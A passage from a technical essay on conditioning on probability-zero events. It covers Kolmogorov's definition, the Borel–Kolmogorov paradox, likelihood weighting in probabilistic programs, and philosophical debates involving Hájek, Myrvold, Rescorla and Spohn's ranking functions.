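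If nobody knows which fault is more credible, the designer can keep every full measure that fits the tables. The network then gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of P=on, which is uninformative but accurately reflects what the designer specified. Wheeler and Cozman favour using sets of measures, and argue that these should be full measures.

In one example, a fair coin decides which of two urns a ball comes from, and each ball is red, green or blue. Each of three candidate distributions rules out a different colour, so every colour has a lowest probability of zero. Someone who refuses to condition on events whose lowest probability is zero gets no answer, whatever colour appears. Discarding the distribution that rules out the observed colour does give answers: heads has probability 1/3 after red, 2/3 after blue, and somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3 after green. Wheeler and Cozman object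 that discarding a distribution destroys information that full measures keep, since the distribution's conditional probabilities may make sense even for a colour it rules out.

Independence is again hard to define for sets of full measures. In an example adapted from Cozman, a flood has probability zero, and two experts give a fault probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. After a flood, the first expert gives the fault probability 0.2 if a gauge reads high and 0.8 if it reads low, and the second gives the reverse. Both think the two readings are equally likely. Learning of the flood and the gauge reading leaves the range at 0.2 to 0.8, so by the usual test for sets the fault is independent of the flood and the reading together. But learning only of the flood narrows the range to the single value 0.5. Testing each expert's measure separately would show that the fault depends on the gauge after a flood.

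## Exact measurements, where every reading has probability zero, 1933 to 2026

A full Popper measure needs extra judgements because a network's tables don't show how one zero compares with another. Continuous variables produce far more zeros, since every exact reading of a snow gauge has probability zero, yet programs routinely condition on such readings without extra judgements. Statisticians do this by dividing probability densities, which are usually positive even where the probabilities are zero.

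### Dividing densities

If a variable Y has density p, the probability that Y lies between a and b is the area under p from a to b. A narrow interval of width w around y therefore has probability of about p(y)·w. For two variables, probabilities are volumes under a joint density p(x, y).

Bayes' rule for densities follows from ordinary conditioning on a narrow interval, as Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, explain. Suppose someone learns only that Y lies in an interval of width w around y. The probability that X lies in an interval of width v around x is then about

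p(x, y)·v·w / (p(y)·w) = v·p(x, y)/p(y).

The width w cancels, so the ratio settles down as w shrinks to zero, provided that the densities vary continuously and p(y) is positive. Dropping the factor v gives the conditional density:

p(x given y) = p(x, y)/p(y) = p(y given x)·p(x)/p(y).

In a network, each continuous variable has a conditional density given its parents instead of a probability table, and the product of these densities is the joint density.

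Jules Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, who is not the Jacobs who compared Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules, uses a model of a person's height that makes a convenient example. The prior for the height h is normal with mean 1.7 m and standard deviation 0.5 m. The measurement is normal around h with standard deviation 0.1 m, and it reads exactly 2.0 m. Leaving out constant factors, the prior density times the density of the reading is

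exp(−½·4·(h − 1.7)²) · exp(−½·100·(h − 2.0)²),

where 4 = 1/0.5² and 100 = 1/0.1². Completing the square turns this into a constant times exp(−½·104·(h − m)²), with m = (4 × 1.7 + 100 × 2.0)/104. The posterior is therefore normal with mean 1.988 m and standard deviation 1/√104, or about 0.098 m. A second reading would need only another multiplication of the same kind.

The division works because, for every possible height, the reading's probability is proportional to the same tiny width, so nobody has to judge how these zeros compare.

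The numerical value of a density depends on its unit, which matters later. Averaged over all heights, the density of a 2.0 m reading is 0.658 per metre, or 0.00658 per centimetre. Here the choice of unit cancels because it multiplies the weight of every height by the same factor.

### Conditioning on a variable instead of an event

In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov gave a definition of conditional probability that needs neither densities nor limits. It treats all the values of Y together. A conditional probability of A given Y is a function g that assigns a number to each value y and satisfies

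P(A and Y in C) = the integral of g(y) over C, weighted by the distribution of Y,

for every set C of values to which the distribution assigns a probability. If Y is discrete, taking C to be a single value of positive probability gives back the ratio formula. If Y is continuous, no single value affects the integral, so the equation constrains g only over ranges of values.

The general version conditions on a sigma-field, a collection of events that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any sequence of them. A sigma-field represents the yes/no questions that an observation answers. For example, the sigma-field of Y contains every event whose occurrence can be determined from the value of Y. A conditional probability of A given a sigma-field is a quantity that depends only on those answers and whose integral over any event E in the sigma-field equals P(A and E).

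This defines the conditional probability of one event A at a time, but users want a whole distribution for X. A regular conditional distribution is a function κ(y, B) that provides one. For each y, it is a probability measure over the sets B, and for each B, it is a conditional probability that X lies in B. Yan and colleagues cite the theorem that such a function always exists if X takes values in a standard Borel space. These spaces include finite sets, the real numbers and finite lists of real numbers.

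Any two regular conditional distributions agree except on a set of values of Y with total probability zero. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with waiting times. An unknown rate θ has a Gamma(2, 2) prior, and the wait Y is exponential with rate θ. After a wait of y, the posterior is Gamma(3, 2 + y), which has mean 3/(2 + y), or about 0.07 when y = 42. If the posterior at y = 42 alone is replaced with an exponential distribution of mean 1, the altered family still satisfies Kolmogorov's definition. Yan and colleagues call such changes trivial because a wait of exactly 42 has probability zero, so nobody will ever encounter the altered posterior.

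That defence assumes that the data come from the model. The assumption does little harm for a continuous reading, because a modeller can choose the family that varies smoothly and let neighbouring values determine the answer at 42. In the power network, however, M=off with L=on has no neighbouring values to determine the answer. Two supposedly perfect snow gauges that read 80 mm and 81 mm raise the same problem, because the model puts all its probability on pairs of equal readings. Kolmogorov himself rejected conditioning on an "isolated hypothesis whose probability equals 0", as quoted in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026). His definition handles routine exact measurements but gives no answer when the evidence contradicts the model.

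### One event and several answers

Kolmogorov had a good reason for this rejection. Let X and Y be independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose someone learns that X + Y = 0. This is equivalent to Y/X = −1, except at the point where both variables are 0. In *The lion in the attic*, Bungert and Wacker (2020) derive the density of X twice, once by conditioning on the sum and once by conditioning on the ratio.

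Conditioning on the sum means looking at a strip |X + Y| < ε, which has the same width everywhere along the line X + Y = 0. The joint density on that line is proportional to exp(−x²), so the conditional density of X is exp(−x²)/√π. Conditioning on the ratio means looking at |Y/X + 1| < ε, or equivalently |X + Y| < ε|X|, which is a wedge whose width is proportional to |x|. The conditional density of X is therefore |x|·exp(−x²), which is zero at x = 0, where the first density peaks.

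Bungert and Wacker point out that countless other answers are possible. For instance, the variable R = (X + Y)·exp((X − Y)²) is also 0 on the line, and the strip where R is near 0 narrows in proportion to exp(−4x²).

| Variable and its value | Conditional density of X, up to a constant | Probability that X is between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y = 0 | exp(−x²) | 0.52 |
| Y/X = −1 | \|x\|·exp(−x²) | 0.22 |
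| R = 0 | exp(−5x²) | 0.89 |

This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. It is consistent with Kolmogorov's definition, because each row belongs to a different family of distributions, and each family averages back to the same prior. Someone who measures the sum could have found 0.1 instead of 0, while someone who measures the ratio could have found −1.1 instead of −1. The conditional distribution depends on these alternatives, which correspond to different lines in the plane.

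Relabelling the values of one variable does not cause this problem. If a measurement y becomes φ(y), where φ is smooth and one-to-one, the density of the data changes by a factor that depends on the observed y but not on the unknown parameters. Yan and colleagues show that this factor cancels, so a height reading in metres and its logarithm give the same posterior. The sum and the ratio group the points of the plane differently, so neither is a relabelling of the other.

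The paradox arises when someone enters an equation between two nodes of a network, such as "these two velocities are equal", without deciding which variable expresses it. It never arises when a user enters readings at the nodes themselves, because each node is already a variable.

### Programs that mix up units

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also draws random values and contains "observe" statements for the evidence. It can represent any Bayesian network and can also let a random draw decide which variables to observe. Most probabilistic programming languages use the continuous version of likelihood weighting, in which each observe statement multiplies the weight of a run by a density.

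Jacobs shows how this goes wrong with a program that draws a height from the prior above and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the program observes a measurement of 2.0 m, and otherwise it observes nothing. Five runs in the language Anglican estimated the mean height at between 1.806 and 1.823 m. When every length was in centimetres instead, the estimates were between 169.4 and 171.5 cm.

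The two results differ because the program adds a density, which is a number per unit of length, to a pure number. Heads has an average weight of 0.658 in metres and 0.00658 in centimetres, while tails has weight 1 in either unit. The program therefore computes (0.658 × 1.988 + 1.7)/1.658, or 1.81 m, when it works in metres, and 170.2 cm when it works in centimetres. In kilometres it would give about 1.99 m.

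By the ratio formula, the correct answer is 1.7 m. The event "tails, or heads with a reading of exactly 2.0" has probability one half. All of that comes from tails, which gives no reading, because any exact reading has probability zero.

Variables that are partly discrete cause the same confusion inside an ordinary two-node network. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (Wu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student who is equally likely to be American or Indian. An American's grade average is exactly 4 with probability 0.01 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 4, and an Indian's follows the same pattern with 10 in place of 4. An average of exactly 4 has probability 0.01 for an American and 0 for an Indian, so a student with that average is certainly American. Likelihood weighting compares the probability 0.01 with the density 0.99/10 = 0.099 and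 gives a probability of 0.91 that the student is Indian.

### Counting the densities

Wu and colleagues repair this with lexicographic likelihood weighting, which gives each run two numbers, a count d that starts at 0 and a weight w that starts at 1. At each observed variable, the algorithm multiplies w by the probability of the observed value given the variable's parents, if that probability is positive. Otherwise, it multiplies w by the density and adds 1 to d. It then finds the lowest d among the runs with positive weight, discards all runs with a higher d, and takes the weighted average of the rest.

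This is because the widths cancel, as before. In each run, a small cube of side s around the evidence has probability of about w·sᵈ, so as s shrinks, the runs with the smallest d outweigh all the others. In the grades example, American runs have d = 0 and Indian runs have d = 1, so only the American runs remain. Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the correct conditional expectation as the number of runs grows.

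They set the algorithm within a more general kind of Bayesian network, where each node's table is replaced by a function from its parents' values to any distribution, whether discrete, continuous or mixed. Each such network determines exactly one joint distribution, even with infinitely many variables, as long as no chain of ancestors is infinite.

The algorithm passed two further tests. In one, a noisy scale compares two halves of a set of coins that may include a slightly heavier fake. The scale always balances if there is no fake, so an exact balance rules one out. Lexicographic weighting always reached this conclusion, while ordinary weighting gave wrong answers that depended on the amount of noise. In the other, six radars track an aircraft, and each almost always reports exactly its maximum range when the aircraft is beyond it. A version of the algorithm for changing states located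 the aircraft accurately over eight time steps, while the ordinary method converged to wrong positions.

These certainties depend on taking "exactly" literally. If a university rounds grade averages to two decimals, an Indian student has a recorded 4.00 with probability 0.00099, and the probability that a student with a recorded 4.00 is American drops from 1 to 0.92. Rounding to one decimal lowers it to 0.69. Counting densities is a good guide only if the instrument's resolution is fine enough to make coincidental matches, such as an Indian student's average rounding to 4.00, negligibly likely.

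The counts behave much as ranks do when ranks stand for orders of magnitude. They add up within a run, and the smallest is kept across runs. Keeping w beside d gives the pair of rank and coefficient that Spohn sketched in 1988. The coefficient w is indispensable here because every run in the height example without the coin has d = 1, so the counts alone would leave all heights equally credible. However, nobody has to judge the counts, because they follow from which variables have densities. This is also why they cannot help the electrician, for whom every run still has w = 0.

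Lexicographic weighting also fails when runs have equal counts but their densities have different units. In another of Jacobs's programs, a coin decides whether to observe a height of 2.0 m or a weight of 90 kg. With his figures, the average densities are 0.658 per metre and 0.0106 per kilogram, so the program gives the height branch probability 0.98. If heights are measured in centimetres, that probability falls to 0.38. Both branches have d = 1, so the algorithm cannot detect the problem.

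A program without branches can also go wrong, through the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose two sound levels x and y have normal priors with means 10 and 15 and standard deviation 5, and someone learns that they are equal. If the program conditions on the levels being equal, x has a mean of 12.5. If it first converts the levels to energies, exp(x) and exp(y), and conditions on those being equal, the mean of x becomes 0, because a band of fixed width in energy covers a much narrower band of levels when the sound is loud.

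Jacobs proposes that programmers state the limit they intend. An observe statement takes an interval whose width is a constant times an infinitesimal ε, with the constant in centimetres for a height and in kilograms for a weight. The program computes with terms of the form rεⁿ, which it combines like pairs of a coefficient and a rank. Changing units no longer changes the answer, but the answer still depends on the ratio between the two constants, which the programmer has to choose.

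### One output for the whole program

Saad objects in an October 2026 paper that the model provides no basis for choosing these constants. In the program with the height and the weight, the odds between the branches are proportional to the ratio of the widths, so changing that ratio changes the posterior.

Saad traces this to the event itself. The coin decides which instrument is in use, so one possible event is "the height reading is 2.0 or the weight reading is 90" and another is "the height reading is 1.0 or the weight reading is 90". These are different events, but they overlap because both hold if the scale shows 90. Two values of a single variable never overlap, so no variable has all such events as its values. Kolmogorov's definition needs such a variable and therefore does not apply.

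Another of Saad's objections applies to limits in general. Suppose events E₁, E₂, … of positive probability shrink to a null event E. As n grows, the probability of each fixed Eₘ given Eₙ tends to 1, but the probability of E given Eₙ stays at 0. A countably additive measure cannot assign these limiting values, so the limits do not form a probability distribution over all events. But Saad also reports Johann Pfanzagl's 1979 theorem that the conditional distributions converge in a weaker sense when the shrinking events are neighbourhoods of a value of one fixed variable. This holds for almost every value and is enough for practical purposes.

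Saad's own language removes observe statements from the branches. Each path through the program ends by returning an output, and a single observe statement at the end fixes the value z of that output. Conditioning then means finding a family of distributions over runs, one for each z, such that each is confined to runs with output z and together they average back to the prior. Mathematicians call such a family a disintegration, and it yields a regular conditional distribution. For the runs x that produce z, Saad derives the rule

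posterior density of x is proportional to (prior density of x)/J(x),

where J(x), a Jacobian, measures how fast the output changes as the random draws change. Only paths with the lowest "observation rank" count. This rank is the number of independent directions in which a path's output can vary, so it generalises the count d of Wu and colleagues.

The rule reproduces both answers to the paradox. If the output is X + Y, J is √2 everywhere on the line, and the density stays proportional to exp(−x²). If the output is Y/X, J is √2/|x| on the line, and dividing by it makes the density proportional to |x|·exp(−x²).

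It also covers exact relations for which ordinary weighting fails. If X is standard normal and someone observes X² = 4, then X must be −2 or 2, with equal probability by symmetry. A sampler that draws X from the prior will never hit either value, so every weight is zero. Programmers often add artificial noise to avoid this, which changes the model. Saad's rule gives each value probability one half, because the two have the same prior density and the same J.

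The drawback is that the programmer has to specify what an observer would see. In the height and weight program, an output that includes the instrument's name is enough to show which branch ran. If the observer hears only that one of two things happened, the program has to include a model of how that report came about.

Saad has not built an implementation and knows of no existing language that supports the theory in full. Finding the lowest rank can require analysing every path, and drawing samples that satisfy an exact relation can be hard. For programs in which the observed quantities are themselves random draws, Saad proves that likelihood weighting can estimate the lowest rank from its own samples and still converge to the right answer.

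Even this theory does not guarantee a posterior at every individual value of z. In one of Saad's examples, an unknown variance has a gamma prior with a small shape parameter, and the reading comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and that variance. If the reading is exactly 0, the total density is infinite and there is no posterior. Saad answers that such a reading has probability zero under the model. For discrete variables, Saad regards conditioning on a value of probability zero as undefined "without controversy", although Popper and Spohn built their theories to define something similar.

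### Whether physics can choose the answer

The paradox has also led to a dispute about Bayesian methods in the physical sciences. Klaus Mosegaard and Andrew Curtis argued in a 2024 preprint that conditional densities are inconsistent and that this invalidates many common methods. In one example, they compute a posterior for two unknown velocities from data, then condition on the velocities being equal, and get an answer that depends on the coordinates.

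Yan and colleagues replied in March 2026 that the last step is not part of Bayesian inference, because it conditions on a null event without naming a variable. They advise a modeller who believes that the velocities are equal to build a model with one velocity, and one who is unsure to give equality a positive probability q and learn about q from the data. This is good advice, but a model with one velocity still needs a prior for that velocity. That prior is exactly the distribution along the line that the paradox left open, and the modeller now has to supply it directly.

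Responding to Yan and colleagues, Mosegaard and Curtis (2026) accept that Kolmogorov's theory is mathematically consistent but deny that it is physically consistent. They imagine meteorites that fall uniformly over a spherical planet. An observer reports that a certain family of them will land on a given great circle, but gives no information about where on it. Conditioning on longitude gives a density proportional to the cosine of the latitude, because meridians crowd together near the poles. Conditioning on distance from the plane of the circle gives a constant density. The first method puts half of the impacts on the circle within 30° of the equator, and the second puts a third there. Mosegaard and Curtis argue that one could measure impacts per unit length with a yardstick, so only the constant density can be right.

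Both answers describe something measurable, so the yardstick does not decide between them. If someone logs the position of every impact for a very long time, the impacts within a kilometre of the circle will have a nearly constant density along it, while those whose longitude rounds to that of the circle will have the cosine density. Yan and colleagues make a similar point in their October 2026 reply, where they treat learning which meridian the meteorites will hit and learning whether they will hit one special circle as different observation processes. The second makes sense if the model gave that circle positive probability beforehand.

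The two sides also disagree about changing the scale of the data, and the algebra supports Yan and colleagues. Mosegaard and Curtis replace a measurement d with tan(d) and obtain a posterior with an extra factor that depends on the unknown parameters. This factor appears because they evaluate the correction for the change of variable at the value the model predicts. It should be evaluated at the observed value, where it is a constant. Yan and colleagues withdrew their criticism of an appendix about the most probable parameter value, which does depend on the choice of parameters.

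### Adding a distance to the model

Some researchers want to condition on a null event without specifying a variable. Bungert and Wacker propose restricting the joint density to the event and rescaling it to integrate to one, measuring size by length, area or their higher-dimensional counterparts. For X + Y = 0 this gives a density proportional to exp(−x²), the same answer as conditioning on the sum X + Y. Conditioning on a variable gives this canonical answer if the variable changes equally fast everywhere on the event, so that the strip around the event has constant width. Bungert and Wacker recommend their method only when nobody has measured a particular variable. Yan and colleagues object that the meaning of events in statistics shouldn't depend on a position in Euclidean space.

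Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, make the distance an explicit part of the model. They start from a prior, a metric that gives the distance between any two points, and a closed event A within the region the prior covers. Among all distributions whose average squared distance from A is at most σ², they choose the one closest to the prior in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. (They cap the distance at some maximum R, which does not affect the final answer.) The solution multiplies the prior by

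exp(−a × squared distance from A)

and rescales, with a just large enough to meet the constraint. As σ shrinks to zero, a grows without limit and the distribution concentrates on A. If these distributions converge, their limit is the posterior.

Given the metric, the posterior is unique. It agrees with the ratio formula when A has positive probability, and with Bayes' rule for densities when someone observes a coordinate in Euclidean space. On the sphere, distance along the surface gives the constant density on every great circle, while distance on a flat map of latitude and longitude gives the cosine density on a meridian.

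Maximum entropy does not choose the metric, so the answer is still ambiguous until someone does. Where Trésor and Lukashchuk's main existence theorem applies, the result also equals the limit of ordinary conditioning on thinner and thinner bands around A, an older idea that they credit to Mosegaard and Albert Tarantola. The entropy argument adds a justification and a practical advantage. Each stage has an explicit density that is positive everywhere, so standard sampling methods can approximate the answer without a formula for A. How large a must be for a given accuracy is still an open question.

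A simulation shows that the choice of metric represents how the measuring instrument errs. An object has a random orientation, and a noisy sensor measures the full orientation. A second instrument selects trials in which the object's compass direction is almost exactly a chosen value, and the analyst estimates the object's tilt. In one version the second instrument's error is an angle in space, as a camera's is, and in the other it is a difference in the number read off a dial. Across 2,000 trials at each noise level, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true tilt about 90 per cent of the time when the analyst's metric matched the instrument. When it did not match, the intervals could be badly calibrated, though the difference vanished when the sensor had little noise.

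Evidence from real data is much weaker. Trésor and Lukashchuk compared metrics using ancient magnetic field directions recorded in rocks at 11 sites, where geological reasoning places the direction on a great circle. Metrics that account for the sphere's curvature predicted held-out measurements better than a flat map at seven of the 11 sites, by an average of only 0.023 in log predictive density. A metric fitted to the data's scatter clearly beat the standard spherical one at the two sites with widely scattered directions, but at only four of the other nine.

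### What a modeller has to specify

When the evidence is a reading at a node, the modeller only has to specify the density of the reading given the node's parents. The node is the variable being conditioned on, and its other possible values are the alternatives that Kolmogorov's definition requires. If the evidence is an equation between nodes, the modeller also has to say which function of the nodes somebody measured. If different runs of a program could produce different kinds of readings, the program needs a single output that describes what the observer sees in every case. If the evidence is a set of points that didn't come from a measurement, the modeller has to supply a metric or state a distribution on the set directly.

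Real instruments report intervals, which provides a way to check these choices. A tape measure reading of 2.00 m to the nearest centimetre means that the measurement lies between 1.995 and 2.005 m. This event has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies. In the height example, conditioning on the interval gives almost the same answer as using densities. Where the answers differ, as with the rounded grades, the interval describes the evidence more accurately. Exact measurements therefore give no reason to replace probability. They require a description of the measurement, whereas the electrician has to revise the model of the meter or the light.

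## Ranks or richer probabilities: the dispute since 2003

Philosophers still disagree about how to handle evidence that contradicts the model, such as M=off with L=on. Some want a richer notion of conditional probability, some think the problem of conditioning on zero-probability events is not worth fixing, and Spohn and others have continued to develop the case for ranking functions.

### Hájek's trouble spots

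Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argued that the ratio formula is a theory of conditional probability, not a definition. People talk about how likely one thing is given another without knowing any formula, so the formula can be wrong about what they mean. Hájek holds that every probability assignment has "trouble spots", where the formula fails although the conditional probability may be perfectly clear. They are possible events to which the assignment gives one of the following:

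- probability zero
- an infinitesimal probability
- a vague probability, such as "somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3"
- no probability at all

The objection from vague probabilities is the easiest for a defender of the ratio formula to answer. Suppose the electrician can narrow the chance of a power cut tomorrow only to between 0.05 and 0.3, and will also toss a fair coin. Given a power cut, heads has probability exactly 1/2. But the probability of "heads and a power cut" is somewhere between 0.025 and 0.15, and dividing one vague number by another does not give a sharp 1/2. Hájek represents a vague opinion by a set of probability functions, and a defender of the ratio can do the same. Every function in the set gives the ratio 1/2, so the formula works when applied to each function separately.

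Events that have no probability, not even zero, are harder to explain away. Imagine a spinner that stops at a uniformly distributed point between 0 and 1. Put two points in the same group if they differ by a rational number, and let C contain one point from each group. Shifting C by every rational amount, and wrapping around at 1, produces countably many copies that do not overlap and together fill the interval. A uniform distribution would make the copies equally probable, so their probabilities would add up to zero or infinity, not 1. C therefore has no probability. Yet a separate fair coin should land heads with probability 1/2 given that the spinner stops in C. The best reply is that no instrument could report that the spinner had stopped in C, so this case never arises as evidence in a network.

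Hájek's "Four Horn theorem" shows that trouble spots are unavoidable, but it applies only when there are uncountably many possible outcomes. The power network has eight settings, and a designer can give each a sharp, positive, real probability, so its zeros are the designer's choice. Hájek also points out that ordinary conditioning creates zeros, and this point does apply to small networks.

Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be basic and that the ratio should constrain it wherever the ratio is defined. As with Popper measures, someone still has to supply the electrician's answer.

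### Whether null conditions are worth the trouble

In *You Can’t Always Get What You Want*, Myrvold (2014) concludes that probabilities given null events are mostly "more trouble than they are worth". Myrvold challenges examples in which such a probability seems to have an obvious value. For example, if a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 turns out to be either 1/4 or 3/4, most people would give each a probability of 1/2.

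Now let Y be the square root of X. Y has density 2y, and the question becomes whether Y is 1/2 or √3/2. The density is √3 times as high at the larger value, which suggests a probability of about 0.37 for the smaller one. The same event therefore gets a different probability when it is described in terms of Y. A rule that all points in a finite set are always equally probable would restore consistency. But then someone who learns that a number is either 1/2 or 9/10 would have to treat the two as equally probable, even if the distribution has a very sharp peak at 1/2.

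Myrvold argues that the obvious answers depend on a hidden assumption of symmetry, which the problem does not dictate. Symmetry can also conflict with countable additivity. Suppose someone learns that a random point on a globe lies on the equator at a rational longitude. Turning the globe by a rational angle maps this set of points onto itself, so symmetry makes them all equally probable. Because there are countably many points, countable additivity would then make their total probability zero or infinity rather than one. One has to give up either symmetry or countable additivity, a choice that never arises when the condition has positive probability.

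Statisticians seem to need to condition on events of probability zero, since a likelihood function gives the probability of the data for each exact value of a parameter. Myrvold replies that one can treat these functions as aids to calculation rather than as conditional probabilities.

This argument is strong against anyone who assumes that probabilities given null conditions are obvious, but weaker against someone who states them. Myrvold asks people who use such probabilities to specify which pairs of events they are defined for and what their values are. The designer of a finite network can do that with an ordered list of measures. An electrician who thinks a wrong meter is more credible than a stray light is also relying on experience with meters and lights, not on symmetry. Myrvold recommends leaving the probability undefined, which would leave the electrician with 0/0.

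### Losing a certainty without leaving probability

Ordinary conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, so it can never remove a certainty, even one that came from misreading a dial. In *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, Rescorla (2024) argues that conditioning on events of probability zero, using Kolmogorov's regular conditional distributions, can remove such a certainty.

In one of Rescorla's examples, John reads a medical report and becomes certain that his test was positive. His probability of having a rare disease rises to 19/58, or about 0.33. He then rereads the report and sees that the test was negative, a result to which he had given probability zero after the first reading. Kolmogorov's definition alone does not help him much, because it requires the conditional probabilities to average out to his opinion before rereading, which gave a negative result no weight. His probability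 of disease given a negative result could therefore be 1/742, 0.9999 or any other value from 0 to 1.

Rescorla closes this gap with a rule called Rigidity. If a person's opinions change only because of a new opinion about the test result, their probabilities conditional on each result should stay the same. Before John opened the report, his probability of having the disease given a negative result was 1/742, by the ratio formula. He keeps that conditional probability while he believes the test was positive, and it becomes his probability of having the disease when he discovers the result was negative.

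A person can repeat this step. Rescorla proves that a conditional distribution remains valid for the opinions it produces, as long as it gives probability 1 to the observation the person has just made. John could therefore reread the report a third time and change his mind again.

A generalised rule covers evidence about a growing number of variables. For example, after a rabid dog bites Pierre, who lives in nineteenth-century Paris, he is certain that he will die before he is 37. He gives probability zero to receiving an effective vaccine. When he receives one, his probability of dying before 37 drops from 1 to 1/2, which is the probability he had always given for someone with both the infection and the vaccine. Both pieces of evidence are true, but the second removes a certainty that came from the first.

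The electrician can use this method throughout the meter and light example. After observing M=off and L=on, the electrician needs the probability of P=on given both. The ratio formula never determined that number, so the electrician must have stated it in advance, as with a Popper measure. When a second look at the meter shows M=on, the electrician replaces M=off with the new reading and looks up the probability of P=on given M=on and L=on, which is 1. This refutes the claim that a probabilistic reasoner cannot recover from a mistaken certainty.

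The method does not explain why the electrician should replace the meter reading and keep the sighting of the light. Rescorla acknowledges that these rules have a related limit. Suppose a scientist's assistant reports a measurement, and the scientist then learns that the assistant is a pathological liar. The scientist should become less certain of the measurement, but the rules do not reduce that certainty.

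Spohn's rule has the same difficulty. Suppose the electrician considers the meter reading independent of whether the room is dim, then glances at the meter and accepts M=off with firmness 2. The rule preserves the independence, so learning that the room was dim leaves the firmness at 2, although it should cast doubt on the glance. The remedy in both theories is again to record how the needle looked to the electrician and to specify how dim light affects such impressions.

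On Rescorla's account, evidence with positive probability can never remove a certainty. Rescorla defends this result against an example by Timothy Williamson, in which someone puts a red ball and a black ball in a bag, then draws a red ball 10,000 times, replacing it each time. Williamson thinks this person should stop being certain of having put a black ball in. Rescorla answers that a person who really was certain should stay certain, and should instead doubt that the black ball is still in the bag. An advocate of ranks would avoid the problem by never treating the original belief as that certain.

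Rescorla, in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, also examines the Dutch book argument for this way of updating. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Earlier versions of the argument assumed that people become certain only of truths, and Rescorla extends it to people who are certain of something false.

### Plain belief and a complete dynamics

Spohn does not want ranks to replace probability everywhere, since he thinks no single theory can serve every purpose. He later argued for ranks on the grounds that they describe plain belief, and how it changes through any number of revisions, better than probability does.

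Plain belief should be consistent, and a person who believes A and B separately should also believe "A and B". Belief defined as a probability above some threshold violates the second requirement. With a threshold of 0.9, three independent propositions of probability 0.95 each count as beliefs, but their conjunction has a probability of only 0.857. Ranks satisfy both requirements at any threshold. If "not A" and "not B" both have ranks above z, then so does "not A or not B", because its rank is the smaller of their ranks.

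A probabilist can reply by defining belief as a probability infinitesimally close to 1, which restores the second requirement for any finite number of beliefs. Another reply is to reject the requirement because small doubts add up, as they did for the plant with 300 valves. This disagreement is about what belief is, and null events do not help to settle it.

In *Ranks AGM Style*, Spohn wrote that belief revision theory "does not deserve its name" until it solves the problem of repeated revision. An example in *Ranking Functions for Belief Change* (2014), by Aaron Hunter (not the Hunter who split rankings into network tables in 1988), shows why an ordering is not enough. Bob believes he has switched off his office lamp, and the possibility that it is still on has rank 3. Alice tells him that it is on, which adds 2 to the rank of "off", and then Eve tells him the same.

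| Reports that the lamp is on | Total for "on" | Total for "off" | Bob's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | off, firmness 3 |
| Alice's | 3 | 2 | off, firmness 1 |
| Alice's and Eve's | 3 | 4 | on, firmness 1 |

After Alice's report, Bob still finds "off" more credible than "on", so his ordering has not changed. But one more report will now change his mind, whereas a single report was not enough before. Representing this difference requires numbers, so the example is a good argument for numbers over orderings. It is not a good argument for ranks over probabilities, since log odds would add up across the two reports in the same way.

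### Getting the numbers from changes in belief

Critics of ranks often ask what the numbers mean. A betting price gives a probability of 0.3 some meaning, but the difference between rank 3 and rank 4 is less clear. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn 2007), a short version of joint work with Matthias Hild, answers by deriving the numbers from plain beliefs. The derivation uses contraction, in which a person gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. To give up the belief in A, one lowers the ranks of all worlds outside A by κ(not-A), so that the lowest of these ranks becomes 0. Revision would not work here because one must choose how firmly to hold the new belief, whereas contraction has only one possible result.

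Suppose two electricians believe that an installation has no fault, and consider four possible faults, at most one of which can be present. They put the faults in the same order of plausibility, but with different gaps between them. Each then gives up three beliefs in turn: that the fuse and the wiring are both sound, that the meter is sound and the light has no second supply, and that the wiring is sound and the light has no second supply.

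| Fault | First electrician: rank at the start and after each step | Second electrician: rank at the start and after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Blown fuse | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Loose wire | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| Faulty meter | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| Second supply | 5, 5, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 1, 0 |

The first step reduces the rank of the loose wire to its distance from the blown fuse, and the second reduces the rank of the second supply to its distance from the faulty meter. The third compares the two distances by subtracting the smaller from both. Spohn's general test has a fourth step, which changes nothing here. The first electrician still disbelieves that the light has a second supply, while the second still disbelieves that a wire is loose. An observer who knew only what they believed after each step could tell which distance was larger for each electrician.

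Enough comparisons of this kind determine all the ranks except for their unit, just as comparisons of lengths determine lengths but not whether to use metres or feet. Hild and Spohn (2008) published the full result and a complete set of laws for repeated contraction in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*. Under one law, if a person disbelieves two propositions that cannot both be true, the order in which the person gives up the two disbeliefs must make no difference. Under another, giving up the disbelief in "one or the other", and then the disbelief in whichever proposition remains disbelieved, must have the same result as giving up the two disbeliefs one after the other.

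The derivation makes ranks as well founded as other psychological quantities, but it assumes many mutually exclusive propositions at every rank, which a small model may not have. If the four faults above had ranks 1, 2, 3 and 7, no series of contractions could distinguish the rank of 7 from a rank of 8. Spohn finds the laws convincing, but concedes that ranking theory has already shaped his intuitions about them. By 2021, experimenters had not directly tested the theory using people's own judgements of disbelief.

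The missing unit also matters when beliefs have more than one source. In the earlier kappa network, the totals after M=off and L=on were 2 for P=on and 4 for P=off. The technician's report then added 3 to the total for P=on, raising it to 5, so the electrician believed the power was off. If we double the electrician's ranks, every contraction gives the same beliefs as before. But the totals become 4 and 8, the report raises the total for P=on only to 7, and the electrician now believes the power is on. Combining the two sources requires a common scale, which contraction does not provide. Error rates put the electrician's meter and the technician on one scale automatically.

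### Odds, stakes and decisions

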